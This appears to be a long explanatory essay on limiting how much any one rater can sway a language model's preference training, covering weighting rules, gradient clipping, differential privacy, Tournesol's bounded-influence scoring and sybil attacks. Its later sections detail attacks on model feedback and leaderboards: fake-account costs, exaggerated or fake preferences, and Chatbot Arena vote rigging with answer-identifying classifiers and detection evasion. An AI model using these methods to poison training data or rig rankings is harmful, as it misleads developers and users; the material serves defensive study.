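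In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues worked out how much a developer gains from knowing who gave each label. They assume a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. If the developer can set how much each person's labels count on each question, ordinary training can reach any weighted average of people's preferences. But if everyone's labels count equally on every question, training can match people's choices with at most one set of preferences, whatever mix of questions the developer uses.

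An example with two people shows why. Ana prefers the long answer to some question by 3 points, and Ben prefers the short one by 1. Their average preference is 1 point in favor of the long answer, which means picking it 73% of the time. Ana picks it 95% of the time and Ben 27%, so if their ratings count equally, the model learns to pick it 61% of the time. Giving Ana 68% of the weight on this question raises that to 73%. On a question where they agree, no adjustment is necessary. The right weights therefore change from question to question, and none of the five rules can produce them, because each depends only on how many ratings someone has given. To find those weights, the developer also has to know how strong Ana's preference is, which takes many of her ratings, so a high volume of ratings from her is useful even if it doesn't in itself give her more weight.

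Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider weights based on need. The developer sets a floor, such as "nobody should be worse off than with a model that picks answers at random", and then does the most good possible without letting anyone fall below it. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested this on preferences estimated for 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Without a floor, every method they compared left some people worse off than random answers would have. The floor prevented that but lowered the average benefit, mostly because of a small number of people with unusual preferences. Under this scheme, someone who gives a lot of feedback could get more weight only if the model would otherwise serve their preferences badly.

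### A test of equal weighting

Very few studies have trained a language model with equal weight per person and measured the effect. The closest is *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026). Its method, Democratic Preference Optimization, also addresses the possibility that raters may not resemble the public, which equal weighting alone does not.

The method borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery within quotas. Sana and colleagues started with 1,394 raters from PRISM and drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They then trained on the panel's comparisons with this loss:

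L = (1/145) × Σ (1/N(i)) × (sum of the losses on person i's comparisons)

N(i) is the number of comparisons person i made, so this is the equal-per-person rule. A second version keeps all 1,394 raters, also divides by N(i), and then multiplies each person's weight by their chance of being drawn for a panel.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. To compare the models at each size, they took 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project, generated 40 questions for each principle, and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers. The ranking was the same at all three sizes. The table gives the results for the largest size. A model's score is how many of the other four models it beat, on average. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so smaller datasets got more passes.

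| Training data | Raters | Equal weight per rater? | Passes through the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 145 | 145 | Yes | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | Apparently not | 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | Yes, before that weighting | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | No | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

Both new versions made at least two changes to the baseline, weighting raters equally and making them more representative, so the study can't show which change helped. Training on all 1,394 raters with the 1/N(i) weight and no other change would have separated the two effects.

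The panel's large lead may come from how many times the model went through its data. Averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, the panel's loss is identical to that of the version with all raters. If representativeness or equal weight explained the lead, that version should have done about as well, but it beat the baseline in only 52% of comparisons, compared with 62% for the panel. The models' scores rose with the number of times each went through its data. Sana and colleagues retrained the two models with small datasets for fewer steps and found the same order with slightly smaller gaps, but even then those models went through their data about 13 and 7 times. They also drew only one panel, so luck may have played a part. The 52% is a fairer measure of what reweighting can do, and it is a small gain on a dataset where no rater had close to the heavy rater's share.

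### When people exaggerate

All of these rules rely on people choosing honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their feedback. Under the proportional and square-root rules, the obvious way to gain influence is to rate more. A cap removes that incentive after 50 ratings and equal weighting removes it after the first, but raters can still exaggerate their preferences.

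Someone who mildly prefers long answers might pick them 73% of the time if they rated honestly, but always picking them moves the model further toward long answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under ordinary training this exaggeration always benefits the rater, even when everyone's weight is fixed in advance. Limiting a rater's weight reduces the benefit. If the heavy rater switches from 73% to 100%, the overall share of choices for long answers rises by 4.5 percentage points under the proportional rule and by less than 0.03 points under equal weighting.

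If everyone exaggerates, the data no longer show how much people care. Suppose 600 people mildly prefer short answers and 400 strongly prefer long ones. When everyone is honest, the first group picks short answers 60% of the time and the second picks long ones 90% of the time, so long answers get 60% of the choices. When everyone exaggerates by always picking the length they prefer, short answers get 60%. Nobody can then gain by exaggerating further, and training amounts to counting the people on each side.

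*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest rater can do much more damage than this in the worst case, even when everyone gives the same number of labels. The paper studies a method that estimates how much each rater likes each feature of an answer and adds up the estimates. A rater can manipulate it by claiming to strongly like a feature that nobody else cares about. For example, if answers with headings also tend to be long, someone who wants long answers can pretend to love headings, and no other rater's preferences will offset the claim.

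Their remedy is to take the median of the estimates instead of the sum. Suppose three people's liking for length is −1, 0.5 and 1. If the third person claims 10, the average jumps from 0.17 to 3.17, but the median stays at 0.5. Raters can still gain something by lying, but the most anyone can gain shrinks as raters supply more labels. As in Freedman's jury, more ratings from a person make the estimate of their views more exact without giving them more votes. But the method needs enough labels from each person to estimate their views, and ten may be too few.

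Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method always makes honesty the best strategy for each of k raters, it can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the possible benefit, or about a tenth of a percent with 1,001 raters. Their proof relies on a theorem about elections, which implies that a voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two options. But the worst case may be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a method that uses a lottery among raters and never rewards lying. On four sets of real preferences, about matters such as kidney allocation and chatbot answers, it lost only a limited part of the benefit.

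*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes attaching a cost to each report, set so that honesty is the rater's best choice. This could work for contractors, whose pay a developer can adjust, but users who rate for free have no pay to lose.

Strategic feedback is probably a minor problem in chatbots for now, as Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge, because few users know or care how their clicks affect training. A more common problem is that people give feedback without having a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that a developer should find out whether responses reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them, because people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. If 600 of the 1,000 ordinary raters have no view on length and pick whichever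 answer looks more thorough at a glance, equal weighting gives 60% of the weight to first impressions. Limiting the heavy rater would not change this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends collecting richer labels, such as ones with three options. A "no preference" button next to the two answers would at least let those 600 people report that they have no view.

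## Building the limit into training

A developer can build a weighting rule into the training code in four common ways, listed from weakest to strongest. The developer can discard a person's ratings beyond a cap, keep them all but shrink their weights, limit how much each person can change the model at each training step, or add enough random noise to hide any one person's effect. Adding noise gives by far the strongest guarantee but also degrades the model the most.

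### Discarding ratings or shrinking their weights

To apply a hard cap, the developer groups the ratings by account and keeps at most a fixed number from each. In the running example, a cap of 50 keeps 50 of the heavy rater's 2,000 ratings and all 10 from each of the other 1,000 people. The heavy rater's share of the data falls from 16.7% to 0.5%. This takes a few lines of code and changes nothing else about training.

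The developer still has to choose which ratings to keep. A random sample is safer than the first 50, which may all come from one evening. Drawing a new sample for each pass through the data lets the model learn from more of the person's ratings without giving that person more weight in any one pass.

Shrinking the weights keeps every rating. The developer multiplies the loss on each of the heavy rater's ratings by 50/2,000, or 1/40, so that together they count as much as 50 ordinary ratings. Processing all 2,000 takes more computing time than processing 50. On a single question, such as whether people like long answers, the benefit is small, because with a within-person correlation of 0.2, 50 ratings provide nearly as much information as 2,000. The benefit is larger for information that differs from one rating to the next, because the hard cap discards 97.5% of it.

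### Clipping each person's push

Some ratings change a model more than others. At each training step, the algorithm calculates a gradient, a list of numbers specifying how to adjust every weight to reduce the loss. A rating that contradicts what the model has learned produces a larger gradient, so fifty such ratings can change the model much more than fifty that agree with it, even though both sets fit under the cap.

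Gradient clipping limits the length of the arrow. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, describe a version for data in which each person supplies many examples. Leaving out the noise for now, each training step works like this:

1. Pick a random batch of people.
2. Pick a few examples from each person and average their gradients.
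3. If a person's average gradient is longer than a limit C, shorten it to C and keep its direction.
4. Average the results across people and update the model.

If C is 1, the algorithm shrinks a person's gradient of length 4 to a quarter of its size and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. Because the algorithm picks people instead of ratings, the heavy rater is no more likely than anyone else to be in a batch. With 100 people per batch, the heavy rater would appear in about one batch in ten, as one person among 100. In ordinary training with batches of 100 ratings, about 17 ratings in each batch would come from them. The procedure therefore follows the equal-per-person rule and adds a second limit.

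Clipping mainly restrains people whose ratings all push the model in the same direction, because the second step averages each person's gradients. When someone's ratings pull in different directions, their gradients partly cancel and the average is short.

Clipping requires a separate gradient for each person, which takes more computation than one gradient for the whole batch, and developers may have to rewrite the code that loads the data. Clipping also limits only a person's direct effect at each step. An early update changes how the model responds to everyone else's later ratings, and these indirect effects can build up, so a developer who clips gradients still can't guarantee that removing one person's feedback would change the final model by less than a stated amount.

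### Adding noise

Random noise can close that gap. After averaging the clipped gradients, the algorithm adds a random amount to every number in the result, scaling the noise in proportion to C. Training twice on the same data produces two different models, and with enough noise the difference one person makes disappears among these random differences.

User-level differential privacy is the formal version of this guarantee. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with all of one person's data added or removed. For every set S of possible models, training must satisfy

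P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that the outcome should be roughly the same whether or not any one person's data was included. A smaller ε makes this guarantee stronger, and δ is a tiny allowance for its failure.

Researchers developed the idea to protect privacy, but it also limits influence, because S can be any behavior the developer worries about. Suppose that without the heavy rater, training would have a 1% chance of producing a model that prefers long answers. Ignoring δ, adding the heavy rater could raise that chance to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, and to at most 20% if ε is 3. If ε is 8, the upper limit is above 100%, so the guarantee sets no useful limit. The heavy rater's actual effect would probably be much smaller than these limits, but a developer who wants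 a meaningful guarantee needs a small ε.

Many systems give this guarantee for each record instead of each person, which protects heavy contributors least. If removing one record satisfies the condition with some ε, the simplest bound for removing k records is k × ε, though tighter bounds exist for common training methods. With an ε of 0.1 per rating, the simplest bound gives someone with 10 ratings an ε of 1 and the heavy rater an ε of 200, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection. Heavy contributors are also among those who need the protection most. *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* describes attacks that reveal whether a developer trained a model on a particular person's data. The most vulnerable people in the study were those who contributed a lot of data and those whose data were unusual.

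### How large the cap should be

A high cap lets one person make a large difference, so hiding that difference takes a lot of noise. A low cap needs less noise but discards more data. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, begin with the simplest case, in which a company wants to publish the total number of ratings without revealing whether any one person took part. It counts at most T ratings from each person, adds up the counts and adds noise with an average size of T/ε. If x(i) is the number of ratings person i gave, the expected error is at most

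T/ε + Σ max(0, x(i) − T)

The first term is the noise, and the second is the number of ratings the cap leaves out. Raising the cap by one adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one rating from each person still above the cap. Raising the cap therefore helps as long as more than 1/ε people are above it, and the best cap is the (1/ε)th-largest contribution.

In the running example with ε = 0.1, the best cap is the tenth-largest contribution, which is 10 ratings. The noise then averages 100 and the cap leaves out 1,990 ratings, for a total error of 2,090. A cap of 2,000 would leave out nothing, but the noise would average 20,000, more than the 12,000 ratings the company is trying to count. The best cap doesn't depend on how far the heavy rater exceeds it, so it would still be 10 if they had given 20,000 ratings instead of 2,000.

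Developers sometimes set the cap at the median contribution instead. Amin and colleagues tested this on MovieLens, which has 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. Neither the median nor the 95th percentile worked well at every value of ε, and their own rule nearly always did better.

Training a model involves a similar trade-off. Very active people often behave differently from everyone else, so capping their contributions changes what the data represent, which Amin and colleagues count as bias. In their analysis, no cap removes both the bias and the noise, however much data there is. If the cap grows with the dataset, one person can always supply the same share of the data, so the noise never becomes negligible. If the cap stays fixed, more and more people reach it until everyone counts equally, so the bias remains. In their simulations, the best caps were high enough to affect only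 two to eight people.

That result depends on treating the per-rating average as the truth. A developer who has decided that people should count equally wants the outcome that Amin and colleagues call bias. For that developer, a low cap loses only the information in the discarded ratings, and with a within-person correlation of 0.2, a cap of about 20 ratings per question would lose little.

Adding raters also helps more than collecting more ratings from the same people. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for several kinds of learning, the accuracy lost to privacy is inversely proportional to the number of people and to the square root of the number of examples each person gives. Halving the loss therefore takes twice as many people or four times as many examples from each person.

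### Why smooth weights can beat a cap

*Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) compares a hard cap on each person's data points with giving those points less weight. If a person has s data points and the limit is h, each point gets a weight proportional to min(h, s)/s. Nobody's total weight exceeds the limit, so privacy requires the same amount of noise as with a cap of h. But the average uses all of each person's data, so more of the random error cancels out.

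Using the best weights instead of the best cap brings a modest gain in estimates of a simple average. The variance with the best cap is never more than four times the variance with the best weights, and in one family of examples the ratio approaches 1.5. The gain has no upper limit in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. There, the weights can also depend on how useful each data point is, whereas a cap discards points regardless of their usefulness.

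Epasto and colleagues tested the regression method on 3,107 drug reviews by 502 users, with ratings from 1 to 10. They protected only the ratings and treated everything else as public. With ε = 1, the average squared error was 3.1 with their weights, 24.8 with the best cap and 95.4 with no limit, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.8, 5.0 and 9.8 points. An error of five points on a ten-point scale makes predictions useless, so only the weights gave useful predictions in this test.

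Their theory assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution, so it leaves out personal leanings, which extra ratings from the same person don't cancel. Smooth weights are still a better default than a hard cap for a developer who has the computing time, because they don't reduce accuracy and sometimes help a lot.

Another approach changes the ratings themselves. In *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) derive a rule for publishing an average with the smallest worst-case error when people contribute unequal amounts. The rule moves a heavy contributor's ratings toward the middle of the scale. In the running example, with ratings from 0 to 1 and ε = 1, each of the heavy rater's ratings would have to lie between 0.4975 and 0.5025, so all 2,000 together could shift the total by at most 10, as much as an ordinary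 person's 10 ratings. In experiments on simulated data, the rule had a much smaller average error than Amin and colleagues' method. It suits a published average better than a reward model, which would learn from the adjusted ratings that 2,000 pairs of answers were almost equally good.

### What the limits cost language models

To measure how much both caps and noise worsen a model's predictions, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 125 million weights, on 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written 2 emails and the busiest 5,049. The table shows the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, so lower is better.

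| Noise | Cap of 2 emails | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| ε = 8 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| ε = 3 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| ε = 1 | 35.7 | 34.3 | 35.2 |

Without noise, raising the cap from 2 to 5 helped a lot, but raising it from 5 to 10 hardly helped. With strict privacy, the higher cap made the model worse, because the extra noise outweighed the extra data. The noise also hurt the model far more than the cap did. At a cap of 10, even the weak privacy guarantee of ε = 8 raised perplexity from 19.5 to 28.5.

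When a sender had fewer emails than the cap allowed, the experiment's code repeated some of them to reach the cap, so everyone counted equally. An ordinary cap would not add these repeats. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have hurt the results.

They also compared capping the dataset in advance with sampling people and clipping each person's gradient. After tuning, clipping per person was slightly better, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 33.5 at ε = 1 and 28.3 against 28.5 at ε = 8. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, using datasets of up to hundreds of thousands of users. They found that sampling by person was significantly better when the privacy guarantee was strict or the computing budget was large. It also worked better when each user's examples were diverse,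 though sampling individual examples was better in some settings.

In theory, a developer can add less noise if different people's gradients are nearly the same. Chua and colleagues examined a method that relies on this and found that it would help only if the gradients were within about a tenth of the clipping limit C of each other. In their data, the typical distance was about C, so people's writing differed too much for the method to work. The same may well be true of people's ratings.

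Developers already use per-person limits in products. Ponomareva and colleagues describe systems that train language models for phone keyboards. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and caps the size of the resulting change in the weights, and the server adds noise to the sum of the changes. A phone must then wait a set number of rounds before taking part again, which limits how often one person can change the model. But these systems can reliably train only models with fewer than 100 million weights, far smaller than those in modern chatbots.

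All of these experiments and products used models trained on text, so the exact loss of accuracy may be different for ratings. A developer concerned mainly with volume, not privacy, can clip each person's gradient without adding noise. This gives up the formal privacy guarantee but probably keeps most of the accuracy.

### Limiting how far one person can move a score

The procedures so far limit what goes into training. Another approach starts from the result. Suppose people score a set of items, such as answers to common questions, and a system combines their scores into one score per item. The system has bounded influence if removing any one person changes each item's score by no more than a set amount L:

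|score with everyone − score without person n| ≤ L, for every item and every person n

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) calls this property Lipschitz resilience. It also limits the influence of groups, since F people can move a score by at most F × L.

The mean doesn't have this property. If only one person has scored an item, the mean equals that person's score, even if it is 1,000. The developer could restrict scores to between −1 and 1, but that person could still set the mean to 1.

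The median usually resists extreme scores, but with a single rater it too equals that person's score. It can also jump when raters are closely split. If six people score an item 1 and five score it −1, the median is 1, but it falls to 0 if one of the six leaves. Items with few raters are common whenever there are more items than people can rate, and a chatbot can produce an almost unlimited number of answers.

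Allouah and colleagues therefore propose the quadratically regularized median. It is the number z that makes the following quantity as small as possible, where θ(n) is the score given by person n:

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θ(n)|

Without the first term, the result would be the ordinary median. The first term works like a spring that pulls the item's score toward 0, the default for an item nobody has rated. The spring pulls with strength z/L, while each person pulls with strength 1 toward the score they gave. The pulls balance when

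z = L × (number of people who scored above z − number who scored below z)

unless z reaches somebody's own score first and stops there. If L is 0.1 and one person scores an item 1, the balance is at 0.1. Three people who score it 1 move it to 0.3, and ten move it to 1. An eleventh person who agrees doesn't move it further.

| Scores people give | Mean | Median | Regularized median, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
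| One person gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Three people give 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ten people give 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One person gives 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Eight people give 1, three give −1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 |

Exaggerating has no effect, since someone who gives a lone item a score of 1,000 moves it no further than someone who gives it a 1. As more people rate an item, the spring has less effect and the result approaches the ordinary median.

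A smaller L gives more protection but requires more raters. With an L of 0.01, it would take 100 people to raise an item's score to 1. Allouah and colleagues prove a similar result for their full method, Mehestan, which also adjusts for some people scoring more generously than others. They show that a number of raters proportional to 1/L is enough to recover a unanimous opinion, but leave open whether a better method could need fewer. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 made Mehestan slightly less accurate when everyone was honest but more accurate when some raters were malicious.

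The guarantee limits how far one person can move each score, but not how many scores they can move. The heavy rater could raise the scores of 2,000 long answers by 0.1 each, and a reward model trained on those scores might learn to prefer long answers in general. A developer training a language model would therefore still need to limit each person's total influence.

### How Tournesol uses bounded influence

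Tournesol is a public website where anyone can help rate YouTube videos. A user picks two videos and indicates, on a scale from −10 to 10, which one YouTube should recommend more widely. Since September 2023, the site has calculated its scores with software that Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) describe in *Solidago*.

Solidago first turns each user's comparisons into scores for the videos they compared, using an extended version of the Bradley-Terry formula. It then puts different users' scores on a common scale and combines them using a version of the regularized median with L set to 0.1. Tournesol's version aims for the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median, which favors videos that nearly everyone considers good over videos that half the users love and half dislike. It also gives less influence to accounts that the site has less reason to trust.

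One feature of Solidago makes each user's influence on a video level off. The software estimates how uncertain each user's score is and gives uncertain scores less pull. If the gap between a user's score and the video's current score equals the uncertainty, the pull is 71% of its maximum. If further comparisons reduce the uncertainty to a quarter of the gap, the pull rises to 97%. More comparisons therefore increase a user's influence on a video at first, but never beyond a fixed limit. An active user can still influence more videos than other users can.

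By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. Each video appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, and some of those may have come from the same user. With L = 0.1, about ten people must agree before an item moves from 0 to 1 under the regularized median, so the limit probably holds down the scores of many good videos. Tournesol accepts this because the limit also makes it hard for a few people to promote a video.

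Hoang and colleagues tested the trade-off with simulated users. A small L gave better results when many users were untrustworthy, while a larger L was more accurate when most were honest. Several active users of the real site thought the new software interpreted their ratings better, but this evidence is weaker because the team had not collected feedback systematically.

### Why each subject needs its own limit

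A cap on each person's total ratings can fail completely on a rare subject. If the only person who rates Latin verse is one of the 1,000 ordinary raters, they supply less than 0.1% of all ratings and are far below a cap of 50, but the model may still learn any odd views they have about Latin verse.

Clipping the person's gradient doesn't solve this, because no other ratings on the subject counteract theirs. Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the hostile ones in the false-headlines experiment for the same reason. Adding noise helps, because user-level differential privacy limits each person's influence on every subject at once, including subjects the developer hasn't thought of. But with enough noise for a strong guarantee, the model can learn almost nothing that only one person teaches it.

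Epasto and colleagues use an example to show why a single cap can't suit every subject. In a simplified version, 100 people each give 10 ratings on one subject. On a second subject, one person gives 10 ratings and 100 others give one each. A cap of 10 ratings per person keeps all the data on the first subject but leaves one person with 9% of the ratings on the second. A cap of 1 reduces that person's share to 1% but discards 90% of the ratings on the first subject.

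A developer can instead set limits for each subject as follows:

1. Sort the ratings by subject, either by having a language model label them or by grouping similar questions.
2. Count the people who rated each subject and calculate its effective number of contributors.
3. Limit each person's weight within each subject as well as overall.
4. Where only a few people have rated a subject, reduce the weight of all its ratings.

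The last step is necessary because no cap can reduce a lone rater's share below 100%. The regularized median automatically keeps an item close to its default until enough people have rated it. When fewer than ten people have rated a subject, a developer could get a similar effect by multiplying the weights on that subject by the number of raters divided by ten. The Latin enthusiast's ratings would then count for a tenth of their usual weight, and the model would mostly keep its existing behavior.

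Limits for each subject can't replace an overall limit. If the developer allowed 10 ratings per subject and set no other limit, the heavy rater could spread 2,000 ratings over 200 subjects and have all of them count. A rater's preference for long answers affects their ratings in every subject, so only an overall limit restrains its influence.

The results also depend on how the developer defines a subject. If the subject is "poetry", other people's ratings of English poems hide that one person supplies all the ratings of Latin verse. If every poem is its own subject, almost every subject has one rater and the model learns very little from anybody. It makes sense to check how concentrated the ratings are at several levels of detail before choosing one.

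### What limits cost honest experts

These limits treat experts and cranks alike. A hard cap of 50 discards 150 of the pharmacist's 200 drug-dose corrections. Shrinking the weights keeps all 200, but each counts for a quarter as much. A regularized median with an L of 0.1 moves a lone correction only a tenth of the way from 0 to 1, so the wrong dose may well stay in place. Strong differential privacy is worse still, because it prevents the model from learning a fact that only one person has supplied. Most of the harm would fall on patients who ask about those drugs.

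Changing the limit can't fix this, because the developer can't tell from the number of ratings whether 200 corrections are right. The developer needs to check them, and can then add the confirmed ones to the training data as its own, with no limit per person. It can also raise the limit for people whose earlier ratings proved accurate. With these exceptions, the limit on unchecked ratings can stay low.

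The limit can also hold back correct feedback from small communities. If only three people regularly rate answers in a minority language, they can move the score only 0.3 of the way, even if they all agree that the model's grammar is wrong. Their complaint is probably correct, but the limit applies equally to three honest speakers and three people playing a joke. Epasto and colleagues likewise acknowledge that differential privacy can affect some users more than others. Raising L for that language would let each of the three do more damage if they were wrong. It would be safer for the developer to recruit seven more speakers, so that all ten could move the score the whole way if they agreed.

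## Stopping one person from counting as many

Training code limits feedback by account, but one person can open many accounts to be counted many times. Security researchers call this a sybil attack. A limit on volume makes such attacks more attractive because it rewards people for spreading their ratings over more accounts.

### Why every limit rewards extra accounts

Let w(n) be the weight a rule gives to an account with n ratings. If the rule gives further ratings less weight, the average weight per rating, w(n)/n, is lower for a busy account than for a quiet one. Now suppose someone spreads n ratings evenly over k accounts. Their total weight is

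k × w(n/k) = n × [w(n/k) ÷ (n/k)]

The part in square brackets is the average weight per rating in an account with few ratings. If the same person used a single account, the total would be n times the average weight in an account with many ratings. That average is lower, so splitting ratings across accounts gives the person more total weight. Splitting makes no difference only if w(a + b) always equals w(a) + w(b), which is the proportional rule, and that rule sets no limit on total weight.

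The table shows the heavy rater's share of the total weight when the same 2,000 ratings come from one account, 200 accounts or 2,000 accounts.

| Rule | 1 account | 200 accounts | 2,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Square-root | 1.4% | 16.7% | 38.7% |
| Cap of 50 ratings | 0.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Statistical, ρ = 0.2 | 0.14% | 16.7% | 35.9% |
| Equal per person | 0.1% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

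If the heavy rater uses 200 accounts with 10 ratings each, every fake account looks like an ordinary rater, so all five rules give the same result. If they use 2,000 accounts with one rating each, equal weighting gives them two thirds of the total weight. Equal weighting best limits a single busy account but is the easiest rule to exploit with many accounts, so saturation limits one person's influence only to the extent that identity checks catch duplicate accounts.

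Economists call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under extra names. When accounts are free, such rules are nearly useless. Suppose a rule chooses between long and short answers. A second vote for long answers may come from a fake account, so it must never help them win. A real second voter looks the same as a fake account, so that person's vote can't help either, and a sensible rule wouldn't let it hurt. Votes after the first on each side therefore can't affect the result. A rule has to treat 1,000 votes to 1 like 1 to 1, for example by tossing a coin.

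A rule can do better if accounts cost money. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, mention a proposal by Wagman and Conitzer to limit how far each voter can shift the chances of each outcome. An attacker who values winning at $100 and pays 10 cents per account gains nothing if each account can shift the chances by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But the limit also applies to real people, so 100 of them could raise their side's chances by only 10 percentage points.

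### What an attack costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimate the cost of an attack by adding up accounts, actions and preparation. For ratings, the cost of the accounts is

(ratings needed ÷ cap) × price of an account

with the number of accounts rounded up. In the running example, the 1,000 ordinary raters favor short answers by 5,500 choices to 4,500, so an attacker needs 1,001 choices of long answers to reverse the default. With a cap of 50, that takes 21 accounts.

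Many services check a new account by texting a code to a phone number, and attackers can buy these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes "SIM farms" that mass-produce fake accounts and a market that openly sells the verifications. The study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), tracks daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Fake accounts would probably cost about as little at a chatbot company that asks only for a phone number.

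| Attack | Accounts | Cost at 8 cents | Cost at $1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the default among 1,000 raters, cap of 50 | 21 | $1.68 | $21.42 |
| The same, cap of 10 | 101 | $8.08 | $103.02 |
| The same among 1 million raters, cap of 10 | 100,001 | $8,000 | $102,001 |
| Give 1,000 ratings in favor of a false headline, cap of 10 | 100 | $8 | $102 |

A large user base makes it hard to change something that everyone rates, but it gives much less protection on a subject that hardly anyone rates. The last row gives an example, using the number of hostile ratings from Hilel and colleagues' experiment.

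Lowering the cap below 10 doesn't increase the number of accounts needed to attack the default, because the cap then discards honest ratings too. With a cap of 1, 101 accounts are still enough.

These prices cover only verification. The Jerusalem Post points out that a platform may still block an account after it passes. If the developer caught nine fake accounts in ten before training, each attack would cost ten times as much, but the cheapest would still cost only $17. Charging for accounts would help more. If only subscribers paying $20 a month could influence the model, 101 accounts would cost $2,020, but the developer would lose feedback from everyone who uses the free version.

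### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards are the easiest place to measure how many ratings an attack needs. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and see the names only after they vote, so an attacker who wants to promote a model has to recognize its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do this, mostly from the words in an answer, and for most models the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time.

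The researchers then added fake votes to a copy of the site's records, which held about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 fake votes, or 0.04% of the total. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Less popular models had fewer votes and were easier to move. Adding 381 fake votes raised the lowest-ranked model in the test by four places. But the target model rarely came up, so the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast the 696 votes.

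Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that attackers can also raise a model's rank by voting in comparisons that don't include it. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for example by lowering the score of a close rival. With 20,000 fake votes, attackers who rigged every comparison raised their model by about 10 places on average, while those who rigged only the comparisons that included it gained 4. Rigging every comparison still gained five or six places when the target never appeared. Reward models use the same formula, so fake ratings of some answers can probably shift the scores of others.

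In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues tested attacks on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 fake votes. The number of fake votes needed grew only about as fast as the number of honest votes.

One of their attacks needs no dishonest votes. The attacker asks questions in a language that the target model handles unusually well, then votes for whichever answer is better. Asking in Hungarian lifted the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Someone could attack a chatbot in a similar way by filling the feedback data with questions that deserve long answers, and a developer looking for false ratings would miss it.

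All of these attacks were simulations. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the real rankings. The site already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Without defenses, the attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier.

Refusing to count repeated prompts should raise the cost of an attack, because the attacker needs a new prompt and a new classifier for each vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate this cost at about $2.20 per prompt, or at least $1,500 for 696 votes. Their estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues found that a single classifier could still support an attack with prompts it had not been trained on.

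Looking for unusual voters works until the attackers adapt. A statistical test can catch someone who votes for one model and picks at random otherwise, but the attacker can avoid it by following the public ranking in comparisons that don't matter to them. The site could then publish a ranking with small random errors and look for voters who copy them, though larger errors make the ranking less useful to everyone else. In Min and colleagues' tests, one kind of attacker cut the detection rate to 20% by voting normally about a fifth of the time, and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

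Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. Attackers who used every comparison still gained six or seven places. Using this filter on training data would seriously harm honest people by deleting the choices of any minority smaller than 30%.

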